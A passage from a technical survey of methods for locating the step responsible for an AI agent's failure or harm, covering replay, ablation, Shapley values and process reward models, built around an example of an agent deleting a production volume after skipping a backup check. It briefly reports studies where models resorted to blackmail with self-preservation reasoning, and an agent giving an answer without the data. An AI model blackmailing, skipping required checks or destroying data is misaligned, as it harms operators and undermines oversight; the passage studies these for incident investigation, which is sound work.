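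For each attempt, a language model names a suspect step and writes a repair, which is either a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. The system restores the run at that point, applies the repair and continues from there three times. Ma and colleagues call a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but at least two follow the repair and get clearly closer to the solution, they call it partly validated. If at least two follow the repair without getting closer, they call it refuted. Everything else is inconclusive, usually because the agent didn't follow the repair.

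| Tasks | Attempts tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA (research questions), from Who&When | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Across these tests, 17.6% to 27.5% of the repaired runs succeeded. On mathematics problems with a different multi-agent system, 49% did.

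More than half of the diagnoses in the table remained inconclusive. In one run, the repair told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved this case and two others. An inconclusive result can therefore help a developer, even if it leaves the diagnosis untested.

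A refuted diagnosis can be partly right. If a run contains two independent errors, the task still fails after one is repaired, so the method rejects a diagnosis that correctly identified that error.

Ma and colleagues didn't run a control that restarts from the same step without the repair. If unrepaired restarts succeeded 28% of the time, as they did from random steps in the simulated back office, then about 19% of worthless repairs would pass the two-out-of-three test. That is a larger share than they validated on the two harder sets. Their agents may well recover far less often, but the experiment can't show whether they do. They compared their method with two others that add criticism at the end of the run, and neither rescued any of 26 failures. But those methods don't restart the agent in the middle, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a restart alone would have helped.

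Luan and colleagues provide better controls on similar web tasks. The table gives the share of their 536 failures that each method repaired.

| Method | Tries | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the beginning | 3 | 6.9% |
| Replay from the last step, no diagnosis | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step, no diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with advice based on the symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

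Luck alone repaired few of these failures, so it is less likely to explain all of Ma and colleagues' successes. Replaying from the suspicious step worked much better than replaying from a random one, but the agent received advice only at the suspicious step. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of finding the right step from the value of good advice. Replaying from a random step with equally specific advice would help to separate them.

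*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that proposes a faulty step, writes a patch for that fault and replays the run with the patch. If the outcome changes, the method compares the failed and repaired runs to refine its choice of step. It targets silent failures, where the agent finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than competing methods that used the same model as judge, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls. The final choice of step is still a model's interpretation, but it takes the result of the replay into account.

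### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair shows that the run was fixable at that step, but not that the step caused the failure. For the deleted volume, repairs at several steps would succeed. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for a family of minimal repairs (all the smallest sets of changes that prevent the failure). It tests single events and pairs, because some failures can be prevented only by changing two events together. The result is a list of places where someone could have prevented the outcome, and the investigator needs one of the definitions of responsibility to choose among them.

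A repaired run can also reach the right result while the original problem remains. In one task that Luan and colleagues used, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it retrieved didn't contain the data. A restarted run never obtained the data either, but it produced the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that the figure was based on general historical patterns.

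Chance can also make a run fail. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once, so labels based on planted errors need a control for chance too.

All these repair rates are for failed tasks. When the outcome is harm, a repair is much weaker evidence that the replaced step was responsible, because stopping is often enough to prevent the harm. An investigator should record whether the repaired agent also completed its job and whether the rules required the replacement step.

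### Runs without a clear turning point

Replay sometimes finds no step to blame. *Before the Fall* tests for this with its minimal failing prefix. If *F*(*t*) is the chance of failure when the agent continues from its history up to step *t*, this is the shortest prefix with

*F*(*t*) − *F*(0) ≥ Δ

where Δ is a chosen margin. In the deleted-volume case, the chance of harm is 0.1425 at the start, 0.475 after the misreading and 0.95 after the skipped check. A margin of 0.3 would select the misreading, and a margin of 0.5 would select the skipped check.

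The experiments used small Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on 120 simulated tasks involving calendars, refunds, files and inventories. The researchers studied both natural failures and runs with a soft fault, which is a planted change to the agent's evidence, memory or tool arguments that did not itself break anything.

| Result of replay | Natural failures | Runs with a soft fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure became likely at some later step | 13 | 7 |
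| Failure was likely from the start | 5 | 20 |
| Results were unstable | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

The second column is more worrying. Every one of these runs had a planted fault, yet replay found a clear onset in only seven of the 50. In 20 runs, the agent was going to fail anyway, so the fault couldn't raise the chance of failure much. In another 23, the reruns disagreed too much to support any answer. An investigation should be able to report "no locatable step" as a result, because a method that always names a step will hide these cases.

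A visible mistake may not be the step responsible for the outcome either, because the agent can recover from it. *Prefix Executability* (2026) examined 200 runs in which an agent based on Llama 4 Maverick used software tools. The agent made an invalid move in 190 of them and still completed the task in 138 of those 190. For example, an agent whose attempt to remove a contact was rejected could look up the missing identifier and try again.

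Stronger agents may leave fewer failures that replay can explain. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a more capable agent than most in their study, 210 attempts produced only three failures that recurred reliably enough to examine. When those three were replayed without any correction, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so the researchers had to discard them.

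Unlike a benchmark designer, an investigator can't discard an incident because it was unlikely. A capable agent restarted from the beginning will probably finish without causing harm, so the investigator learns more by restarting it from later and later points in the recorded run and seeing where the chance of harm begins to rise.

### Cost, simulated tools and validation

Testing every step takes a lot of computing because each rerun continues to the end. For a run of 66 steps, 20 reruns from every step come to about 44,000 agent steps, or 670 times the original run, and 200 reruns from every step come to 6,700 times. Bonagiri and colleagues spent only about $130 on model calls for all their experiments, but their tasks were short and models predicted many of the outcomes. Canale and Soulis limited the computing they needed by studying small agents, because they estimated that continuing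 with a leading model would take 10 to 100 times as much.

An investigator can avoid most of this work by testing a few restart points first, then concentrating on the stretch where the chance of harm rises. This can miss a step that raised the chance if a later step lowered it again, so the investigator should also test steps that a judge considers suspicious and places where a rule required a check.

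Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, avoid reruns. They start from a user's complaint, trace the error back through the run and have a language model evaluate proposed repairs. This takes much less compute, but the result is again a prediction about what a repair would do. *GraphOPD* (2026) and *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) replay only a sample of runs and use the results to check scores that take less compute to produce. Researchers use these scores in training agents.

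Simulated tools make replay safe and can make it exact. In the simulated back office, the software re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each reply matches the original byte for byte before anyone changes a step. This check serves much the same purpose as a replay certificate for the part of the run before the change. But after the change, any difference between the simulation and the real system can distort the result. If a simulated storage system always allows a deletion that the real one would sometimes have blocked, the restart probabilities for every step before the deletion will be too high.

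The validation of Causal Agent Replay is limited. Shah tested it on two synthetic models, which are small programs with a known causal structure. One mainly tests the single-step method. It has three steps, and the middle one decides the outcome. The method correctly identified the middle step and found no significant effect after it. The other mainly tests Shapley values and produces a bad outcome only when two errors occur together. On that model, the single-step effects added up to more than the true total.

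Neither test resembles the deleted volume case, where a small chance of rescue remains until the end and the answer changes with the budget. Shah's example of a customer-service agent that issues a wrong refund involves a harmful action, but it uses simulated tools and illustrates the method without measuring its accuracy. A more demanding test would run a real language model in a simulated company where researchers set some of the probabilities, for instance by having a tool return a misleading volume list in exactly 30% of runs. They could then check how often the method names the right step at 20, 50 and 200 reruns, and how often it names a step when none was responsible.

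## Removing steps and dividing responsibility among them

Ablation tests which parts of the earlier record the agent was relying on, whereas redrawing a decision only shows how often the agent would have acted differently at that point. The investigator restores the run at a later point and deletes, masks or neutralises one item in the agent's history, then lets the agent continue and measures how the chance of harm changes.

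In the deleted-volume case, the investigator could restore the run to just before the plan at step 3 and cut the agent's remark that the volume holds test data. If the agent plans the deletion less often in reruns, the plan depended on that remark. If it plans the deletion just as often, the remark may still have mattered, because the agent can draw the same wrong conclusion again from the volume list. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly reports that deleting a single step of a model's written reasoning, or replacing it with filler, revealed little about the step's role, apparently because the model recovered the answer from other steps.

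A cut can also change behaviour for the wrong reason. A tool call without a reply, or a plan that refers to a missing remark, is unlike anything in a normal run, and the agent may react to the gap. The usual remedy is a placebo, neutral text of the same length in the same place:

effect of an item = P(harm | item kept) − P(harm | placebo in its place)

Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 95% of continuations with the remark, 60% with the remark removed and 90% with a placebo in its place. Removing the remark lowers the deletion rate by 35 percentage points, but only 5 of those points are due to what the remark said, since the rate is still 90% with the placebo.

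Placebo runs need the same settings as the repair runs they are compared with. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that REFLECT, which patches a suspected fault and replays the run, tested its repairs at temperature 0 but its placebo and wrong-step controls at 0.2. Any difference between the repairs and the controls could therefore come partly from the temperature.

### Four ways to edit the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four edits that an investigator can make while holding the environment fixed.

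| Edit | A use in the deleted-volume case |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Correct the remark that calls the volume a test volume |
| Change who is said to have written a passage | Present the same remark as a colleague's message |
| Insert filler of equal length | Replace the remark with neutral text |
| Inject an error | Add the wrong remark to a run in which the agent read the list correctly |

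The precedent for repair is *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with number values, had them keep a running sum over many turns, and rewrote their earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so an effect found in one model may be absent in another.

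Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, changed the apparent author of a false claim. They placed the claim in a model's own reasoning and, in some versions, repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's reply or a stored memory. In ten of 12 settings, the best external label significantly raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The relabelled versions showed the claim twice, so they differed from the original in repetition as well as label. In a further test on one model, they attributed part of the gain to setting the copy apart from the surrounding text and the rest to the label. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so more explicit corrections didn't mean more correct answers.

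The precedent for filler comes from repeated games in which two or three agents can cooperate or exploit each other. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. In one game, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The length of the history was therefore not the main problem. But the invented records also set an example of cooperation, so measuring how much harm the real records did would require neutral filler.

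For injection, Pakhomov and Nijkamp point to an experiment by Min and colleagues on compaction summaries. At 590 points where a summary had replaced older history, the researchers continued the agent separately with the new summary and with a less shortened history. The extra burden from the summary, as the study scored it, rose from 0.131 after one action to 0.509 after five, so an investigator who stopped after one action would have missed most of it. Nobody measured whether the environments restored for these runs matched the originals.

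### When the damage is already in the world

An edited history can contradict the environment. If the investigator restores the run after step 5 and rewrites the history so that the agent read the list correctly, the volume is still missing, which could not have resulted from the history the agent now sees. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that such an edit measures only the direct effect of what the agent is shown. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to restart before the error or repair the history and the environment together.

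In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) had seven models fix 304 real software bugs arranged in 100 chains, where later bugs touch the same code as earlier ones. The models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each bug started from a correct repository. They fixed 36.5% when the repository contained the model's own earlier patches and a fresh agent, with no memory of the earlier conversation, tackled each bug. When the conversation was kept as well, they fixed 36.9%.

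Deleting the whole conversation changed the result by 0.4 percentage points, while the agent's earlier work had lowered it by 22.4. Someone who tested only the effect of the conversation would have concluded that the earlier steps hardly mattered. The later bugs weren't harder in themselves. From a correct start, GPT-5.5 fixed 61%, 70% and 76% of the first, second and third bugs in a chain, but when it built on its own patches, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%.

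Of 663 later failures in the simplest configuration, 318 (48%) disappeared when the agent started from a correct repository. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 to inherited damage, but some may have disappeared by chance. Where they could trace the damage to a single file, missing edits outnumbered excessive ones by about nine to one. In one chain, an agent changed the two files named in a bug report but left out three supporting changes, so a later test failed even though the later fix was correct. Removing recorded actions can't reveal this kind of omission or the skipped backup check.

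Errors can also persist in an agent's stored memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing the memory helped more than repairing the question that carried the error forward, and that repairing both almost stopped the error from spreading.

### Ablation inside the reasoning text

A single step may contain a long stretch of written reasoning, and the responsible part may be one sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by one 14-billion-parameter model, averaging 144 sentences each. They restarted the model 100 times from each sentence and compared the final answers:

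importance(*s*) = *D*[ *p*(answer | a different sentence replaces *s*) ‖ *p*(answer | *s* kept) ]

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. The researchers counted only restarts whose new sentence differed in meaning from the old one, because replacing a sentence with a paraphrase is a poor test of what the original contributed.

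Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea mattered more than calculations. In one solution, the model was heading for the wrong answer of 20 binary digits until sentence 13, where it switched to another way of converting the number, which led to the correct answer of 19. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, sentence 13 looked unimportant, because it helped only once the later calculations were done.

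Bogdan and colleagues also tried ablation in the strict sense, blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later words changed. The results correlated with those from restarts in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.20. The two methods measure somewhat different things, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

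Removed ideas also tend to come back. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and called the number of attempts the idea's resilience. In scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects.

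The same experiments give a reason to distrust handwritten edits. When the researchers inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, 24.5% had no effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11.4% of sentences with a similar purpose that the model had generated at that point. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. An investigator who writes a correction into the history and sees no change may have learned only that the agent ignored an out-of-place sentence.

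Later work suggests that most sentences have little influence. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and don't change it afterward. They estimated this from the answer the model would give at each point, a measure related to the forced answers that missed sentence 13. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also found that consequential steps are fairly rare. Models trained to spot them from the text did reasonably well on wrong answers and poorly on right ones. These findings concern reasoning, mostly about problems with a known answer, and nobody has shown that they apply to agents that run for hundreds of steps.

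### Why one-at-a-time tests miscount

Every test so far changes one thing at a time, which gives misleading totals of responsibility when a failure needs several steps together. In the deleted-volume example with known probabilities, harm requires the misreading, the skipped check and the deletion. Correcting any one of these prevents the loss, so each appears fully responsible, and their shares add up to 300%.

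The opposite happens when either of two steps is enough to cause the harm, as when two reviewers both approved a deletion that needed only one approval. Removing either approval alone changes nothing, so the total responsibility assigned is zero. Shah adds that the same pair of steps can produce both mistakes. If harm requires two errors, each looks fully responsible when the other is held fixed, but almost irrelevant when the agent generates the other step again.

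### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. For an agent run, let *v*(*S*) be the chance of harm when the steps in a set *S* stay as recorded and the agent decides all the others afresh. With *n* steps, the share of step *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out step *i*. In words, start with no steps fixed, fix them one at a time in some order, and note how much each one raises the chance of harm. Then average over all possible orders.

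In the example, the misreading, the skipped check and the deletion have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, so the chance of harm is 0.1425 when no step is held fixed. Holding a step fixed as it happened sets its probability to 1. Steps 1, 3 and 6 never change the chance of harm, so they get zero responsibility. The other three steps can be fixed in six different orders.

| Order of fixing | Step 2, misreading | Step 4, skipped check | Step 5, deletion |
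|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.3325 | 0.4750 | 0.0500 |
| 2, 5, 4 | 0.3325 | 0.5000 | 0.0250 |
| 4, 2, 5 | 0.6650 | 0.1425 | 0.0500 |
| 4, 5, 2 | 0.7000 | 0.1425 | 0.0150 |
| 5, 2, 4 | 0.3500 | 0.5000 | 0.0075 |
| 5, 4, 2 | 0.7000 | 0.1500 | 0.0075 |
| Average | 0.513 | 0.318 | 0.026 |

The averages add up to 0.8575, the full rise from 0.1425 to 1.

The first row takes the steps in the order they happened, and it matches the rises found by restarting the run from each step. The skipped check ranks first in that row, but the misreading ranks first in the Shapley average because, when the agent decides again, it is less likely to repeat the misreading than to skip the check. The first row describes how the danger grew during this run, while the average also gives weight to orders in which the steps could not have happened. An investigator who reports only one of these rankings should explain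 why.

In Shah's synthetic model, harm requires two errors. The estimated Shapley shares of the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The correct total is 0.91, which implies that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30% of the time, so the exact shares are 0.455, 0.455 and 0. The estimated shares added up to 0.909, but this is a weak check because the contributions within each ordering of the steps cancel except for the first and last values of *v*. Even a badly wrong split would have about the right sum.

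### Cost, sampling error and impossible combinations

The number of combinations doubles with every step. Six steps have 64 combinations, and the 66 steps of an average run in Canale and Soulis's simulated back office have about 7 × 10¹⁹. Shah therefore samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse. Even 100 orders of 66 steps, with 20 reruns per combination, would take 132,000 reruns. *SkillShapley* (2026), which values the steps of an agent's written instructions, notes that most existing estimators assume testing a combination takes little compute. A shortlist of five suspect steps is more practical because it has only 32 combinations.

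Small shares are also hard to measure. With 20 reruns of every combination in the three-step example, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.13 for steps 2 and 4 and ±0.11 for step 5. The investigator would need more than 300 reruns of each combination to distinguish the deletion's share of 0.026 from zero. Stopping early to save computation can make the estimates worse, and Shah avoids a common early-stopping shortcut because it can skip a decisive late step.

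Some combinations of corrected and recorded steps make no sense, and more reruns can't fix that. Suppose the agent reads the list correctly but the investigator keeps step 5 as recorded. In the calculation above, keeping step 5 means that the agent carries out its new plan and deletes a real test volume. But the command in the log deletes the production volume. If the investigator's software repeats that exact command, the data are lost whatever the agent read, and the deletion gets the largest share of responsibility. The next table shows how much this choice and two others affect the result.

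| Assumption | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated above | 0.513 | 0.318 | 0.026 |
| Holding step 5 repeats the exact command | 0.222 | 0.127 | 0.509 |
| The agent skips the check 90% of the time, not 50% | 0.649 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Correct actions, not fresh decisions, replace the steps not held | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Shares of responsibility also depend on how the log divides the run into steps. If harm requires two decisions, and each is compared with a correct action in its place, each decision gets 1/2. If the logging software records one of those decisions as two steps, both needed for the harm, each of the three steps gets 1/3, and that decision's share rises to 2/3.

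### Shares and blame

Shapley's rule gives equal shares to steps that always make the same difference to the outcome. This is a reasonable default when nothing else distinguishes the steps, but the shares depend only on how each step changed the chance of harm. Suppose one of the two reviewers had a forged report that the volume was safe to delete, and the other approved without looking. Each gets 1/2, and would get the same if the company had required both approvals.

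The third row of the table gives a stronger reason not to treat the shares as blame. An agent that skips the check nine times in ten is more careless than one that skips it half the time, yet the skipped check gets a share of only 0.064 for the first agent, compared with 0.318 for the second. This happens because the calculation compares the agent's action with what it usually does, so the share shrinks as skipping becomes more habitual. Replacing the skipped check with the action the runbook required removes this effect, but the standard then comes from the runbook rather than from Shapley's rule.

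A legal judgement also depends on facts that the calculation leaves out, such as who had a duty to prevent the loss and what they could have known. The skipped check accounts for 37% of the total in the original calculation, but all three steps belong to one agent, so the figure is not a reason to charge anyone 37% of the damages.

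## Process reward models and credit assignment from reinforcement learning

Restarting a run hundreds of times takes a lot of computing, and it is impossible if nobody saved the system's state. Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem of tracing an outcome to earlier steps long before anyone investigated agent incidents. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward (a number for how well things went), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The reward often comes only at the end, so, as Marvin Minsky pointed out in 1961, somebody has to decide how much credit each earlier decision deserves. Researchers call this temporal credit assignment.

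Some widely used training methods do almost no credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, explains that the simplest methods give every word of a run the same credit. A wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

### Value and advantage

More careful methods start from two averages. The value of a state *s* is the average final reward *R* if the agent carries on from there, and *Q* is the same average if it first takes action *a*. The advantage of the action is the difference:

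*V*(*s*) = E[*R* | *s*]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* | *s*, *a*]

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

An action with a negative advantage leaves the agent worse off than its usual behaviour in that state would.

To apply this to harm, let *R* be 1 if the customer data survive and 0 if they are lost. The value is then one minus the restart probability. In the deleted-volume example with known probabilities, the value starts at 0.8575 and falls at three steps.

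| Step | Change in value | Chance of harm multiplied by | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Misreads the volume list | −0.3325 | 3.33 | 0.513 |
| 4. Skips the backup check | −0.475 | 2.00 | 0.318 |
| 5. Deletes the volume | −0.05 | 1.05 | 0.026 |

The misreading has the largest Shapley value because it more than triples the chance of harm, while the skipped check only doubles it (third column). The value still falls most at the skipped check because the chance of harm was already 47.5% by step 4, so doubling it added another 47.5 percentage points. The chance was only 14% before the misreading, which added 33 points.

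A step can therefore score higher just because it came later. Shapley values average over all possible orders. Their shares of the total (60%, 37% and 3%) are close to those on a logarithmic scale (62%, 36% and 3%), where a doubling counts the same whenever it happens.

### Separating decisions from luck

The change in value over a step depends on the tool's reply as well as the agent's decision. If the agent runs the backup check and the tool times out, the value falls even though the decision was right. The advantage avoids this by averaging over the replies the tool might have given.

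Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use later events to estimate value. If the rest of the record shows that the backup system was down all day, the expected outcome was poor whatever the agent did, and its action should get less of the blame. They require that the later information reveal nothing about the agent's own actions, because the estimate could otherwise include the effect they want to measure.

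Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. One version scores an action in a run that ended with outcome *z* as

1 − π(*a* | *s*) / *h*(*a* | *s*, *z*)

multiplied by the size of the outcome, where *h* is the probability of the action given that outcome. The data are lost only if all three things go wrong, so *h* is 1 for each of them. The misreading scores 0.7, the skipped check 0.5 and the deletion 0.05. Knowing that the harm happened removes the benefit of coming later, and the misreading ranks first again.

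Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use a small test to show that the advantage doesn't measure whether an action gives the agent control over the result. An agent that acts at random first chooses one of two branches. On one branch its last action decides whether it gets the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. Both branches offer a 50% chance of reward, so the first action has an advantage of zero whichever branch the agent chooses.

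Their own method computes Shapley values with a rule for combinations that make no sense, such as a correct reading followed by the recorded deletion command. The rule keeps a recorded action only if the agent reaches the same state as in the original run. Otherwise, the agent decides again. The table shows the resulting shares for the deleted volume.

The rule will be hard to use for language-model agents. Their state includes every word so far, so just rewording step 1 would create a new state, force new decisions at every later step, and give step 1 part of the responsibility. Someone would have to decide which differences between states matter. Li, Lee and Bareinboim tested the method in small environments where a computer can list every state.

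With several agents, credit assignment must also identify whose action mattered. COMA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) compares the team's expected reward with the average reward if one agent chose again while the others' actions stayed fixed. Like the but-for test, it assigns no responsibility to either of two reviewers if both approved and one approval would have been enough.

### How a process reward model learns to score steps

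Exact values are available only in invented examples, so for real runs researchers train a model to estimate them. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole run, while a process reward model scores each step based on that step and the history before it. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which applies process reward models to agents that analyse data, notes that developers usually add or average the step scores to grade the run. Developers mostly use these scores to choose among several attempts or to provide rewards in training.

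The training labels can come from people. Lightman and colleagues (2023) established this approach with PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Labelling agents' steps takes more work, because the labeller has to understand the tools and rules as well as the reasoning.

Labels can also come from repeated rollouts. A program has the language model finish a partial solution many times and records the share of correct answers. This share is a restart probability for success, so a model trained on such labels learns to predict from the text what an investigator would otherwise measure by experiment. The same approach could predict harm if the program checked each rollout for it, but rare harms would require many rollouts. If harm follows from a given point 1% of the time, 20 rollouts from that point will show no harm in about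 82% of cases.

The prediction also depends on which model's rollouts supplied the labels. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that the chance of success depends on which model continues the work, and that the reward model's input doesn't include this information. A reward model whose only input is the record would therefore have to give the careful and the careless agent described earlier the same scores.

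Logs without rollouts are an even weaker basis for assigning credit, and Zhang proves that they may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent runs a disk repair exactly when a disk has a fault that the log doesn't record, and no data are ever lost. The logs would be the same whether the repair saved the data on the faulty disks, or those data were safe anyway and a repair would have destroyed the data on the healthy disks. Zhang therefore treats reward models' scores as only a substitute for causal evidence until somebody has checked them against interventions or continued runs.

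### Progress Advantage

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without labels or a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning usually starts from an existing version of a language model, the reference, and penalises the new version for moving too far from it. In theory, the best policy under this penalty is

π\*(*a* | *s*) = π_ref(*a* | *s*) × exp(*Q*\*(*s*, *a*)/β) / *Z*(*s*)

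where β is the strength of the penalty and *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The value of the state under this policy is β log *Z*(*s*), so taking logarithms gives

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*) = β log [ π\*(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*) ]

The left side is an advantage, and anyone with both versions of the model can compute the two probabilities that make up most of the right side. Oh and colleagues call this quantity Progress Advantage. For example, if training lowered the probability of skipping the backup check from 50% to 10%, skipping it scores −1.6β.

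The formula scores single tokens, so the researchers combine the token scores into a score for each step. They identify the step with the lowest score, where the running total drops most, as the responsible one.

On the long runs in Who&When, Progress Advantage did about as well as *AgenTracer*. This is a good result for a method that needs no step labels, but *AgenTracer* found only 20.7% of the labelled steps on those runs in the comparison by Rafi and colleagues. The theory also doesn't fully cover this use, because small open-weight models scored runs produced by agents based on GPT-4o. The scores therefore reflect what the small models learned in training, which may differ from the chance that the original agents would recover.

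Oh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict a customer-service agent's success. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Scorer | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Advantage | 0.781 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.644 | 0.818 |
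| ThinkPRM-14B, trained on mathematics | 0.520 | 0.591 |

These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 25 ways to combine token scores in each setting. When they used the same method in every setting, the Claude judge ranked first and Progress Advantage second. The airline set is also small, with only 50 tasks.

An investigator would also need the reference version, which companies seldom release. Oh and colleagues trained a small model on a box-pushing puzzle, so they knew its true reference. Progress Advantage picked a successful attempt for every puzzle when it used that reference, but it did only 4.1 percentage points better than a random choice when it used an earlier public version instead.

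### Step-level results for agents

Two benchmarks test how well models judge the individual steps of agents that use tools. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the model 984 pairs of actions, each with one correct action and one plausible but wrong one, so guessing gets half of the pairs right on average.

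| Test | Scorer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Label every step | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% |
| Find the first wrong step | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 65.8% |
| Find the first wrong step | Kimi K2.5, with reasoning (best open-weight model) | 62.4% |
| Choose the better action | Reward model trained on tool use | 78.6% |
| Choose the better action | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1% |
| Choose the better action | Four reward models for mathematics or web browsing | 49.2% to 52.8% |

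The gap between 81.6% and 65.8% matters most for attribution. Fan and colleagues label every step that depends on a mistake as wrong until the agent corrects it, so a scorer can get many labels right by recognising the consequences of a mistake and still miss the step where it began. Even 65.8% is a generous estimate of how well a scorer would do in an investigation, because nearly half the runs had succeeded and a scorer got credit for reporting no error in a run without one. The runs were also short, with group averages between 3 and 16 steps. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

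Fan and colleagues analysed the errors of two models, and both labelled too many steps as helpful. The GPT-6 models in Shen and colleagues' study had the opposite bias, so the direction varies between models.

The last row of the table shows that reward models for mathematics and web browsing performed close to chance when judging other tools. In *ToolPRMBench*, even models trained on tool use did not always transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task. Two versions that learned by imitating labelled examples lost 20.4% and 13.6% in relative terms, while a version trained by reinforcement learning gained 21.8%. When a reward model picked the right action less than half the time, using it to choose among an agent's attempts often made the agent worse.

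### Overconfidence on unfamiliar runs

A score of 0.9 should mean that about nine in ten such runs succeed. Researchers call a model with this property calibrated, and they measure the shortfall by sorting predictions into groups with similar scores:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |average score − actual success rate|

Park and colleagues found that even leading process reward models for mathematics tend to overestimate success, especially when a weak model does the work or the problems are harder than those in training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports the same tendency and offers another way to correct it.

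Overconfidence does little damage when a developer only wants to pick the best of several attempts, because the model can still rank them correctly. It does more damage to attribution by largest drop, which depends on the differences between scores. Suppose the true chance that the data survive is 86% at the start, 53% after the misreading and 5% after the skipped check, but an overconfident model estimates 97%, 90% and 55%. The model has the order right, but its largest drop comes at the deletion (step 5) instead of the skipped check (step 4), so an investigator would name the wrong step.

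The corrections compare predicted and actual success across rollouts from many partial runs. They help only if those runs resemble the one under investigation, which is hard to ensure for an unusual incident.

### When a harmful step earns a high score

Most of these models learn to predict whether the agent will complete its task. This is a serious problem when using them to locate the step responsible for harm, because a step can both advance the task and cause the harm.

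The skipped check is an example. Suppose the agent has misread the list and its task counts as done once it has freed disk space. If it runs the check, it discovers the mistake and stops without finishing the task. If it skips the check, it deletes the volume 95% of the time. Skipping therefore raises the chance of completing the task from 47.5% to 95%, and raises the chance of losing the data by the same amount. A perfectly accurate model of task success would give this step a high score.

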